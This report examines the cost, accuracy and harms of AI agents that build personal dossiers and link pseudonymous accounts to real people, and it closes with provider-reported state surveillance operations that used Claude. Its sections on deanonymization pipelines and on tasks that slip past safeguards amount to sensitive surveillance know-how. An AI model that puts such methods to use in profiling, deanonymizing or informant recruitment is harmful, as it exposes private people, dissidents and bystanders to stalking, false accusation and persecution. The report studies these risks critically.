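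The agent would be far cheaper than a firm that pooled the three investigators' answers, but it might score higher or lower. The agent scored 78%, or about 69 right answers. It alone found 15 of those, and at least one investigator also found each of the other 54. The three may also have found some of the 19 answers that the agent missed. If each investigator worked on every question, the firm would have scored between 61% and 83%, at a cost of about $850 per person.

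The sample of seven volunteers is small. If the 88 questions were independent, the margin of error on a score of 55% would be about ten percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because a volunteer with a rare surname or relatives who share a lot makes a dozen questions easier at once. Three investigators are also too few to represent a profession in which skill presumably varies a good deal. Both sides faced the same questions, so an easy set would have raised both scores. The 18-fold difference in cost is too large to be due to chance, but the agent's lead at the higher budget could easily shrink in a bigger test.

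The rules also put the investigators at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge. The investigators could not interview anyone, visit a place or consult offline sources. A detective who wants to know whether two people live together can ring the neighbours or watch the home from a car, and some clients pay mostly for this kind of work. The test better represents someone who works only online, such as a fraudster in another country.

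An investigator's fee also covers checking the findings critically and answering for them to a client. Someone who pays $16 for the agent's work has to do both themselves. If a law firm had an investigator spend two hours checking the agent's answers, at the average rate of $72 an hour, the total would be $160, and the saving would fall from 18-fold to less than twofold. A fraudster can skip the checking and keep the whole saving.

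### Breadth, speed and price

Chen and colleagues measured how much an agent can find without being told what to look for. Their 30 volunteers were all researchers, whose names and affiliations are easy to find on academic websites. From there, the agent had to filter out a lot of irrelevant material and reconcile conflicting sources. For under $3 per person, it produced about 96 facts, 93% of which were correct. Human experts averaged 15.4 facts, all correct.

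The agent supplied about 89 true facts and nearly seven false ones per person. At $72 an hour, a true fact from the investigators would cost about $1.40, compared with about three cents from the agent. The agent was therefore some 40 times cheaper per true fact, but only about seven times cheaper per profile.

The time the agent needed is less clear. The study's abstract gives a figure of within ten minutes per profile, but the detailed results give about 21 minutes for the run that produced 96 facts. The experts took about 18 minutes, so the agent was slightly slower at finishing one profile, though it found nearly six times as many true facts. The discrepancy hardly matters to a buyer who can run a hundred copies at once, but quoting ten minutes and 96 facts together wrongly implies that they describe the same run.

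Counting facts is also a crude way to compare investigators, because a middle name counts as much as the name of a child's school. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the sensitivity of the findings as a separate measure of an attacker's success, alongside their number and accuracy. An expert who stops after 18 minutes may have found what she thought mattered. Someone with a grudge or a plan for blackmail usually wants one or two particular facts, so the 88 set questions are a better guide to the chances of finding them than the total number of facts found.

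Researchers are unusually easy to profile. Their careers depend on publishing under their own names, and universities keep pages about grants, talks and prizes online for years. Starting with a profile that gives someone's employer and field also makes it much easier for the agent to tell which records refer to that person. A warehouse worker called David Jones has left less information online and shares his name with many more people. An agent would probably find fewer facts about him and get more of them wrong, but a study of academics can't show how large the difference would be.

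An earlier system worked from much less material. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, profiled pseudonymous accounts using only the accounts' own posts and comments. They used four agents, of which one planned, one collected a batch of posts, one extracted personal details, and one merged these into the profile and resolved contradictions. The agents repeated this cycle until no posts remained. Dividing the work mattered at the time because a model did poorly when it was given all of a user's posts at once and told to write a profile.

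The researchers ran the system on 250 Reddit users, each with about 860 posts and comments. It inferred an average of 86 personal attributes per user, including occupation, health conditions and relationships. They report that it was more than 120 times faster than human profilers and 50 times cheaper. The system used GPT-4 for this test, a model that is now several generations old. The researchers deliberately left out any step that would connect an account to a real name, and the system did not search the web.

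People could limit what that system learned about them by posting less or using several names. The agents of 2026 also read what other people have published. Antipov notes that some of the most unexpected findings about the volunteers came from information that relatives or acquaintances had left online. Someone who has never had a social media account can still appear in a sister's wedding photographs or an employer's newsletter, and has little control over either.

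The savings of fifty, seven and eighteen times do not form a trend, because they come from different tasks. One comes from reading a single account, another from short searches about academics, and the last from four hours of professional work on intrusive questions. Together they show only that the agent produces savings and that most adults in rich countries can afford to use it.

### What the volunteers found in their dossiers

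After an ethics review, Paleka and colleagues had their agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers to see how people judge a complete dossier about themselves, which set questions don't show. The agent needed only a name and enough extra information to rule out namesakes. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

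About 80% of the volunteers saw at least one fact they thought extremely hard to find, and the median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. The agent occasionally found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. It inferred some of these from details that looked harmless separately, so the volunteer could not have prevented the discovery by taking down a single page. Twelve percent of volunteers doubted that a specialist could have compiled such a dossier at all. If the median guess of 30 hours per dossier is right, one investigator would have needed 4,200 hours, or more than two working years, to compile all 140.

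About 50 volunteers did not complete the exercise. They may have found their dossiers dull, too long or upsetting, and each reason would bias the results in a different direction. People with a dangerous secret also have good reason not to volunteer, so the sample probably underrepresents the people a dossier could hurt most.

The score of 8.2 is an overall impression, and a volunteer who has just read eleven surprising and true things about herself may rate generously. A closer examination of 20 volunteers' dossiers provides better evidence. About 3% of the statements were false, and nobody could say with confidence whether another 2% or so were true. This is a stricter test than the earlier Reddit study used, in which two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences by hand and accepted each only if both agreed. Du and colleagues could not ask the pseudonymous users themselves, so they could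 check only whether an inference fitted the posts. If a fifty-year-old man always claimed online to be thirty, this method would count "thirty" as correct.

A low error rate doesn't measure what a dossier leaves out. In the test against investigators, the agent did not correctly answer 22% of the questions even with the larger budget. A client who reads a 12,800-word dossier may assume it covers everything important. If a dossier on a business partner doesn't mention a bankruptcy, the partner may never have been bankrupt, or the agent may have missed the record.

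Accurate facts could also do harm. Of the volunteers who answered the questionnaire, 27%, or about 24 people, thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them, 爱范儿 reports. The rest rated the danger lower, which suggests that most people can be surprised by a dossier without finding it dangerous. But the harm depends on the circumstances of the person profiled. Most people would not mind a page that gives their working days and the town where they live, but those are the two most dangerous facts in the file on Ana Verhoeven, who moved to get away from a violent partner.

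Many of the findings also concern people other than the volunteers, such as their parents, partners and former partners, who presumably had not consented. The volunteers could weigh the risk to themselves, but they were in a poor position to accept it on behalf of someone else, such as an estranged father. The researchers have not released the agent, which seems reasonable given what it found, although it makes the experiment hard for outsiders to repeat.

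### False statements in a mostly true file

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers, although only about 3% of the statements in the 20 closely examined ones were false. The two figures fit together once the length of a dossier comes into it. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the rest, the chance that a dossier of n statements contains at least one false one is

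1 − 0.97ⁿ

With a hundred statements, the chance of at least one being false is already 95%. A text of 12,800 words probably contains several hundred statements. If it contained 200, or one for every 64 words, the average dossier would have six false statements, and only about one dossier in 400 would have none. Long dossiers without mistakes would be rare even if the agent improved a great deal.

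Most of the mistakes are trivial, but 爱范儿 reports that the volunteers thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause major harm. At the assumed six false statements per dossier, that is about 0.8 seriously harmful falsehoods per person. An employer who ordered dossiers on a thousand applicants would receive nearly 800 such falsehoods. The calculation is rough, because the 200 statements are an assumption and the two percentages may come from different sets of dossiers, but only a very large correction would make the number negligible.

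The false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements is the most instructive case. An agent could plausibly make such a claim by looking for confirmation of an achievement, finding none, and treating the gap as evidence of exaggeration. Suppose that Ana qualified at a small physiotherapy school that closed in 2009 and never put its records online. An agent that compares her clinic's website with the available registers might write that she "appears to have overstated her qualifications". A clinic considering her for a job would see a careful report that links to genuine sources and gets her address, former employers and running times right, so it would have no obvious reason to doubt the sentence that leads it to reject her.

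Spot checks give little protection against this. If 3% of the statements in a dossier are false, a reader who checks five at random has an 86% chance of finding all five correct, and will then probably trust the rest more. She would need to check about 98 to have a 95% chance of catching even one false statement. It makes more sense to ignore the harmless details and check every claim that would change the decision. Where possible, that includes asking the person concerned, since Ana, for example, could have produced her diploma in a minute.

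Errors also tend to cluster, because one false match leads to others. Error rates can therefore differ widely between people even when the average is 3%. They are probably higher for people with common names or with relatives who share their first name.

The 2% of statements that nobody could settle cause another problem, because they are harder to rebut than plainly false ones. If a profile hints that a woman's grandfather left his last post under suspicion, she can't do much about it when everyone who would know is dead. A human investigator might leave out such a hint because she could not vouch for it. The experts in Chen and colleagues' study made no mistakes in their 15 or so facts, probably in part because they reported only what they were sure of.

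An agent could imitate that restraint by dropping its less certain findings. The system that profiled Reddit users gave each inference a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded everything below 4, which was less than 2% of the inferences. Such a filter works well if almost everything is right. When 3% or 7% of statements are false, it helps only if the false ones receive lower scores than the true ones, and an agent that has confused two people may be as sure of the wrong person as it would have been of the right one.

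Accuracy of 93% or 97% is a poor standard for a decision about a particular person. The agent is also cheap enough that people order dossiers they would never have hired a human investigator to compile, so some of its errors are additional to those investigators would have made.

### What $100,000 would buy

A fixed budget shows what the prices mean in practice. The table divides $100,000 by the cost of each kind of investigation.

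| What the buyer gets for each person | Cost per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 hours of an investigator's time | $2,200 | about 45 |
| About four hours of an investigator's time (55% of set questions right) | $284 | about 350 |
| A full dossier from an agent | $100 | 1,000 |
| An agent's answers (78% of set questions right) | $70 | about 1,430 |
| An agent's answers (55% of set questions right) | $16 | 6,250 |
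| A short profile of an academic from an agent | $3 | about 33,000 |

With $100,000, a buyer who accepts the investigators' level of success can now cover 6,250 people instead of about 350. A buyer who wants the better answers can cover about four times as many people as before. Covering 350 people at the investigators' standard now costs about $5,600, which a small criminal group, a local political campaign or a landlord with several buildings could afford. These new buyers may matter more than those who already had $100,000 to spend.

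The table counts investigations, so it does not show that 18 times as many people will come to harm. Most investigations of ordinary people turn up nothing that a criminal could use. A buyer who investigates 6,250 people chosen at random will mostly learn about their jobs, relatives and addresses. At $16, the agent also fails to answer 45% of the questions correctly.

The later stages of an attack also use up the budget. Suppose that a fraudster must spend another $500 on each target after profiling them. A budget of $100,000 then pays for about 128 attempts with human investigators and about 194 with the agent at $16 per target, only one and a half times as many. But deception is getting cheaper too. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimated the cost of running a romance scam with AI agents in a synthetic online environment, and found that medium-sized open models could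 cut it by more than 90% compared with human labour. If the $500 fell to $50, the budget would cover about 1,500 attempts with the agent, roughly twelve times the original number. These figures count attempts rather than successes, and the estimated saving on deception comes from a simulation, not from scams on real victims.

Some harms need no second step after profiling. An employer who screens every applicant, or a ministry that keeps a file on everyone who signed a petition, affects people as soon as someone reads the dossier and acts on it. The number of people harmed could then rise nearly in proportion to the number profiled, and those harmed would include people whose dossiers are wrong. The budget example is a fair guide here if the organisation wants to cover more people. If it was already investigating everyone it cared about, it will probably just save money or buy longer dossiers.

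The budget is irrelevant to someone looking for one person. Ana's former partner could perhaps have found $284 for an investigator, though the investigator might have asked why he wanted to know. He cares whether $16, $70, or a few hundred dollars spent on repeated attempts will get him the name of one town. The published comparisons provide little evidence about this, because an average over a dozen questions doesn't give the success rate for a current address, and volunteers who agreed to be investigated are unlikely to have spent the previous year hiding.

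## Linking pseudonymous accounts to real people

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built starts from a name, which a pseudonymous writer withholds. For most of the web's history, that was enough to keep strangers from connecting her posts with her job or address. The link can be made in either direction. If Ana Verhoeven posts in a support forum under an invented name, a hostile reader might want to find out who she is, or her former partner, who knows her name, might want to find her account.

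### Why pseudonyms used to hold

A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify a person. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that about 87% of Americans have a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and linked them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their program compared titles, scores and dates, and gave more weight to obscure films. In the version that Lermen and colleagues later used for comparison, a match on a film with c reviewers has a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so a match on a film that ten people reviewed counts nearly five times as much as a match on one that 100,000 people reviewed.

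Attacks of this kind needed two tables that recorded the same kinds of facts. A forum account contains jokes, complaints and advice instead, so until recently a person had to read it all, guess who might have written it and check the guess. Skilled investigators could do that, but they saved the effort for important targets. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. This automated the reading, but a person still had to use the list of traits to find a name.

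Agents can now repeat the old attacks without a purpose-built program. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of 1,000 Netflix users and a few deliberately blurred ratings from one of them. With only two ratings, an agent based on GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time and one based on Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

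The researchers also tested an agent with web access on 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. The agent named ten of the 40 users, and the researchers could corroborate all ten from public evidence. They had chosen the 40 from about 1.6 million histories because the searches repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the rate for the average user would be far lower than one in four. For the ten who were named, however, any old searches about illness, debt or divorce can now be linked to a known person.

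### Hacker News users without their names

Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process on forum accounts in February 2026. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the user.

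The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. It found 67% of all true matches (its recall), and 90% of its identifications were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or at most about $6 per correct name.

Results depended heavily on what people wrote about. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit and gave five wrong names. Among people who had asked for career advice there, it identified only 9 of 36 and gave one wrong name. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs in general terms and had little distinctive detail left after the researchers removed the identifiers.

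### Interviews with the names removed

All these people had been open about who they were. Anthropic's published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work are a more realistic test, because the company removed identifying details before releasing them in December 2025. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in the interviews. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or abstained on the other 22. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University had already shown in January 2026 that agents could identify some of the interviewed scientists.

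Nobody outside Anthropic can check the matches against the interviewees' real identities, so these counts depend on how strictly researchers judge the evidence. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 verified matches from a review of all 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports 53 from the same interviews, but includes cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as the co-authors of a paper.

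To be able to check every match, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five best systems, two of which used open models, identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. This rate is higher than the 3.4% for the real interviews because everyone in the artificial set had a public web page with matching details, and because the researchers used a fairly small model on the real interviews and counted only matches they could verify. Neither figure is a good estimate for the general population.

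The agents had the most difficulty finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in a search result, the agents identified that person 91% of the time. Three of the open models also named 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using what they had learned in training.

Removing names from a text does little against this kind of search, because a job, a project and a period of years can together identify someone. Li and colleagues ran standard name-removal software on their 53 identifiable interviews, and agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of them, depending on the model. The researchers then built a system that looks for unusual details in each interview and rewrites them. This left at most seven interviews identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information in their test of usefulness to researchers. An organisation can use such a tool before it publishes, but it can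 do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Wen and Li notified Anthropic of their matches and withheld the identities.

An agent may link records even when the person analysing such data doesn't intend to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues gave agents two invented tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Exactly one person appeared in both. They asked only for routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still linked the two records in 14 to 16 of every 20 cases, while GPT-5 did so in at most five. A standing instruction to protect privacy nearly eliminated the links, but it also made Claude 4.5 refuse legitimate work. When Wen and Li tried a similar instruction, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%. In 37% of the cases where an agent then withheld the name, the agent had already come across that name while searching.

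### Matching accounts in bulk

Searching the web for one person at a time gives small samples, and it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built another system that compares two fixed collections of profiles. It works in four stages:

- **Extract** turns a person's posts into a short summary of identifying facts.
- **Search** reduces a large pool of candidates to a shortlist.
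- **Reason** picks the likeliest candidate from the shortlist, or none.
- **Calibrate** scores how sure the match is, so that the user can discard doubtful ones.

In the main test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News users, and every profile had a true match in the pool. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches returned were correct, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1% of the true matches, or one person. The Search stage alone found 4.4%, and adding the Reason stage raised this to 45.1%, or about 445 people.

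Larger candidate pools made the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Extrapolating that trend gives a recall of about 45% with a million candidates, but a real pool of that size might contain many more people who closely resemble one another.

How much a person reveals matters more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in Reddit's largest film community with the same people's comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions on films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test simulated people abandoning an account and opening a new one by splitting the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts at least a year apart. The system matched the two parts for 67% of them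 at 90% precision. A new account therefore gives weak protection to someone who keeps writing about the same town, job and hobbies.

### What carries over to careful users

People who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than people who hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues therefore accept that their recall figures are probably too high for careful users.

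They think the rate of wrong names does carry over to average accounts. A well-calibrated system should abstain when an account reveals little, and they see no reason why it would guess wrongly more often about an average account than about the ones they tested. This is plausible, but it depends on the calibration holding for people who behave differently, such as those who plant false details about themselves. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with false ones, accuracy fell by more than half, but several agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their candidate, who was the right person. An agent that explains away contrary evidence could keep a wrong candidate in the same way.

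The rate is also uncertain because it is based on very few errors. At 99% precision, 445 correct names come with only four or five wrong ones, or about 0.46% of the 987 profiles. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%.

### When most accounts have no match

Even if the rate of wrong names stays the same, precision changes when many of the accounts belong to people who are not in the pool at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match and R the recall. Let m be the rate of wrong names among accounts that have a match, and f the rate among accounts that have none. Then

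precision = πR / (πR + πm + (1 − π)f)

Every account in the LinkedIn test had a match (π = 1), so the false match rate for accounts without one (f) did not affect precision. The system matched 45.1% of accounts to the right person (R) and 0.46% to the wrong person (m), so its precision was 99%. Now suppose someone runs the system on 100,000 accounts, only some of which have a match, and f is also 0.46%.

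| Share of accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,100 | 456 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,510 | 456 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 451 | 456 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 456 | 9% |

If only 1 account in 100 has a match, about half the names returned by a system that was 99% precise in the test will be wrong. If the account holders are also careful, so that recall falls from 45% to 5%, the system will return 50 right names and still return 456 wrong ones for every 100,000 accounts. These figures assume a value for f, the share of accounts without a match that are given a name, because every profile in the LinkedIn test had a match. f could well be higher than m, the share of accounts with a match that are given the wrong name, because any name the system returns is wrong when the right person is missing from the pool.

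A user can require more confidence in each match and accept fewer names. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit data by adding 5,000 accounts that had no match. They report that, at 90% precision, recall stayed at 9% or more even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match, and they conjecture that the method would still find some people in such hard conditions.

That may be true, but a sample of 5,000 accounts is too small to establish it. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would correctly identify nine of them. For 90% precision, it could wrongly name only one of the other 999,900. Even if it made no such errors in a sample of 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 5,000, which would mean some 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

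### Naming the writer of a single text

Newer models can sometimes name a writer without searching or comparing accounts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The texts included about 15,000 reviews that researchers had written anonymously for a machine learning conference in 2020. Their authorship had never been public, but Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

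On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. The results depend on how much of a person's writing a model has probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time. It was also much more accurate in a community for C++ programmers (79%) than in one for questions about anthropology (13%).

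Reddit normally displays the username above a comment, and a username is not a real name, so the Reddit result matters mainly if someone has separated a text from its account, or if the same skill works on a second, secret account. Desai and colleagues did not test the secret-account case. The conference reviews come closer to it because academics publish papers under their own names and review other people's anonymously.

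When Fable 5.2, the best model, gave an answer with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model. A user who avoids the big providers may therefore get many more confident answers that name the wrong person.

Writers have few defences. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. Having an AI system rewrite a comment to disguise its style lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit from 17% to 10%. The two Claude models refused to answer more often than the others, but still did so for fewer than 2% of the texts.

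### People wrongly and rightly named

Each of the 456 people the system wrongly names in the example resembles the real writer in trade, town or interests, because the system picked them for those resemblances. Someone who checks a match by comparing biographies will find the same resemblances and may become more confident in the wrong name. The accused person then has to show that the account isn't hers, which is harder than proving she has a degree. If the account belongs to an abuser or an extremist, people who have seen her name online will probably act against her before she can do so.

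A police state can check the system's matches against phone records or by searching people's homes. Before running the system, it does not know which 1 in 100 of the accounts belong to people in its files. Afterwards it has 907 names, about half of them right. It may also arrest everyone named, so the errors that make the method unfair give dissidents little protection. Lermen and colleagues say likely users include governments that want to identify dissidents, journalists and activists. They doubt that AI companies could reliably block such work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. They also suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts, though this would not affect copies that others already hold.

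The odds are different for whistleblowers because an employer often knows that the writer is one of its staff. The pool of candidates is then small, and nearly every account the employer investigates has a match in it. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 82% with 100 candidates. Desai and colleagues also found that giving Fable 5.2 the public list of conference reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of the reviews from 55% to 76%, although some of the true authors were not on the list.

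Both figures come from people with a lot of public writing, which many employees don't have. Desai and colleagues found that models almost never identified unfamiliar writers. But an employer has years of its staff's emails and reports to compare with an anonymous complaint. It also knows who attended the meeting that the complaint describes, so it can still identify a writer who disguises her style from the details she includes.

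## What providers have reported about surveillance and profiling

The experiments described so far used volunteers, test accounts and published datasets. AI companies can see some of the people who profile others against their will, because those people are their customers. Some companies publish misuse reports, accounts of users they banned for harmful activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed one on surveillance and covers operations the company disrupted between January and July. Government bodies, or contractors and vendors working for governments, ran most of these operations.

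Anthropic's cases show what kind of help the operators wanted, but not how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and warns that they aren't typical misuse. A model can collect data about a person by searching the web and opening pages, as the research agents in the experiments did. It can translate, sort and summarise data that the user supplies. It can also write a program that keeps collecting data without further help from the model. A safeguard may cover one of these tasks and miss the others. For example, an assistant that refuses to look people up may still summarise a thousand posts that a police officer pastes in.

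### One operator in place of an analyst team

An operator in China used Claude to write dossiers on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora across Asia. The subjects included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups, and people connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some held high office and others were private citizens. Anthropic calls the group GTG-14020 and believes it was aligned with the Chinese government. One user said they worked as an information security officer for the Chinese state.

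Each dossier followed a template with headings for the person's activities concerning China, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a term the Communist Party's United Front Work Department uses for leverage over someone. Claude translated source material from several languages, summarised it and formatted the result. The operation covered Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo as well as LinkedIn, Instagram and Facebook, and much of the material from them was probably public. The operator also gathered immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings, which are less likely to have come from public pages.

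The religious affairs office that produces thousands of investigations a month once had many teams of analysts, according to Anthropic. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that users like these are "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus". But somebody still has to read the dossiers and decide what to do about the people in them. At 2,000 a month, an office that works 22 days would finish about 90 a day, and one supervisor reading for eight hours would have about five minutes for each. Many may have been filed unread, but an official can still open one years later when its subject applies for a visa.

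The template also makes errors more likely, because a heading for scandals encourages the model to write something under it. The agent in the study by Paleka and colleagues falsely accused one volunteer even without such a heading. Anthropic does not report any arrest, threat or approach resulting from these dossiers.

Another Chinese operator (GTG-14022) used Claude to turn foreign news into briefings for officials. An automated pipeline took in 15 to 30 or more articles a day, and Claude scored each for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official terminology. The briefings treated dissidents, ethnic minorities, diaspora communities and foreign media as threats to stability. Some recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. Anthropic has medium confidence that the operator was a contractor with government clients.

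Anthropic names only open sources for this operation: news sites and public platforms such as X, YouTube and Weibo. Press offices and embassies pay for similar daily summaries. This operator had a different purpose and hardly hid it, instructing Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. Here too, Anthropic reports the briefings but does not report that they harmed anyone.

### Police lists and protest routes

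Anthropic also banned a cluster of accounts (GTG-14021) linked to Chinese municipal police and state security. The users worked on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect material through a browser, query a closed government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. One subject was a well-known account that republishes protest footage and censored news from inside China.

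A user at a police academy obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". It covered intercepting people before they could petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. The user apparently started from an internal weekly report, so Claude was probably sorting people the police already knew about. The case is serious because of what the categories mean for the ten people. Claude saved little time, since an officer can assign someone to a category in a few minutes.

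Every day, a local state security bureau's software scraped a fixed list of civil society websites, and Claude then wrote a briefing on dissidents and organisations abroad. The bureau turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. The bureau also asked for details of events overseas, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

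Organisers publish a march's route so that supporters can join. A security bureau that copies it into a file violates contextual integrity, even though the route was public. Anthropic regards these requests as scouting ahead of an operation and the most serious part of the case. It does not report any confrontation at the events or any police action against the ten citizens. It could hardly have known of any, because its servers do not record what officers do after reading an answer.

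### Recruiting informants in Syria

The Chinese operation that came closest to its targets concerned Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010). Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. Some had recently joined units of the new Syrian army that China considers terrorist, and the operator wanted informants with access to those units. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

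Separate software had copied conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms, and picked out people who might respond to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also looked for targets who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could act on that information.

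The operator, who spoke no Arabic, then wrote to people in Syria over several days and offered to pay for reports on the units. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and checked the deception for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary.

In the religious affairs desk case, AI mainly saved labour, but here it supplied a skill the operator lacked. Although a security service can hire Arabic speakers, a small contractor may not have one available, let alone one who knows military slang and is willing to deceive people for days. This case is therefore better evidence that agents let more people do such work.

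Whether the sources were open depends on how the operator got into the chat groups. Under the Berkeley Protocol's definition, a group that anyone may join could count as open, but one that the operator entered under false pretences probably would not. As for harm, people in Syria did receive these approaches, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of them accepted. The operator also located specific Uyghur businesses and planned to have journalists in the diaspora mass-reported to the platforms they use. Both outcomes are unknown.

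### Tools for other people to use

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform (GTG-54009). The company traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, each with a confidence rating. The system sorted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural.

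Claude analysed posts that the operator supplied, and Anthropic does not establish how the operator obtained them. Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for online personas that were probably fake. The platform was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone used the later stages of S2T's surveillance system against real targets. Unusually, the case has outside support. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a brochure in leaked Colombian military files to describe an S2T product whose features closely match what Anthropic saw.

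Confidence ratings of political belief deserve some suspicion. The classifier might label a teenager an opponent with 80% confidence after they share a single joke about the government. The number makes a guess look like a measurement, and an official who receives only the final table can't tell that the evidence was one joke.

Two linked Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts (GTG-34007), and Anthropic has high confidence that both were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security bodies. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the country. That unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would need about 430 hours to read them all, or nearly eleven working weeks. Ordinary software could already map who replies to whom, so Claude was mainly useful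 for judging what the tweets meant.

The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, or more than 17 a day. The figure suggests how large the operation was, but it covers the whole organisation and doesn't isolate Claude's contribution.

The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while harvesting the identities of social media users in bulk. A member of the unit put the extension to real use. It collected data covertly, not from open sources. Both units supplied data to a central case system in which a person's file held a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab marked "action". Anthropic doesn't report what actions followed.

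A Malian case (GTG-50027) is borderline for this report because it relied on intercepted telephone traffic rather than open sources. A single consultant used Claude to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. In one component, a language model writes a dossier on any phone number, and the developer removed that component's warrant requirement at the operator's request. Anthropic's ban ended the design work, but the platform kept running because the service runs everything on its own machines.

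### Who collected the data

The table separates the model's part in each operation from the kind of data and from what is known about the effect on people.

| Operation | What Claude did | Where the data came from | Known effect on the people profiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossiers on religious leaders | Processed | Social media, probably much of it open, and some material of unclear origin | None reported |
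| Chinese police and state security reports | Collected and processed | Open websites, internal reports and a government database | None reported, though one report named ten people for "control" |
| Press briefings for Chinese officials | Processed | Open news and social media | None reported |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Processed, and helped with live conversations | Chat groups, of which some may have been private | The operator contacted people and offered money |
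| Commercial vendor | Processed, and wrote posts for probably fake personas | Social media posts | None found, as the platform was a pilot |
| Iranian units | Processed tweets and wrote software for collecting | Open posts, covertly harvested identities and state records | A unit harvested identities in bulk |
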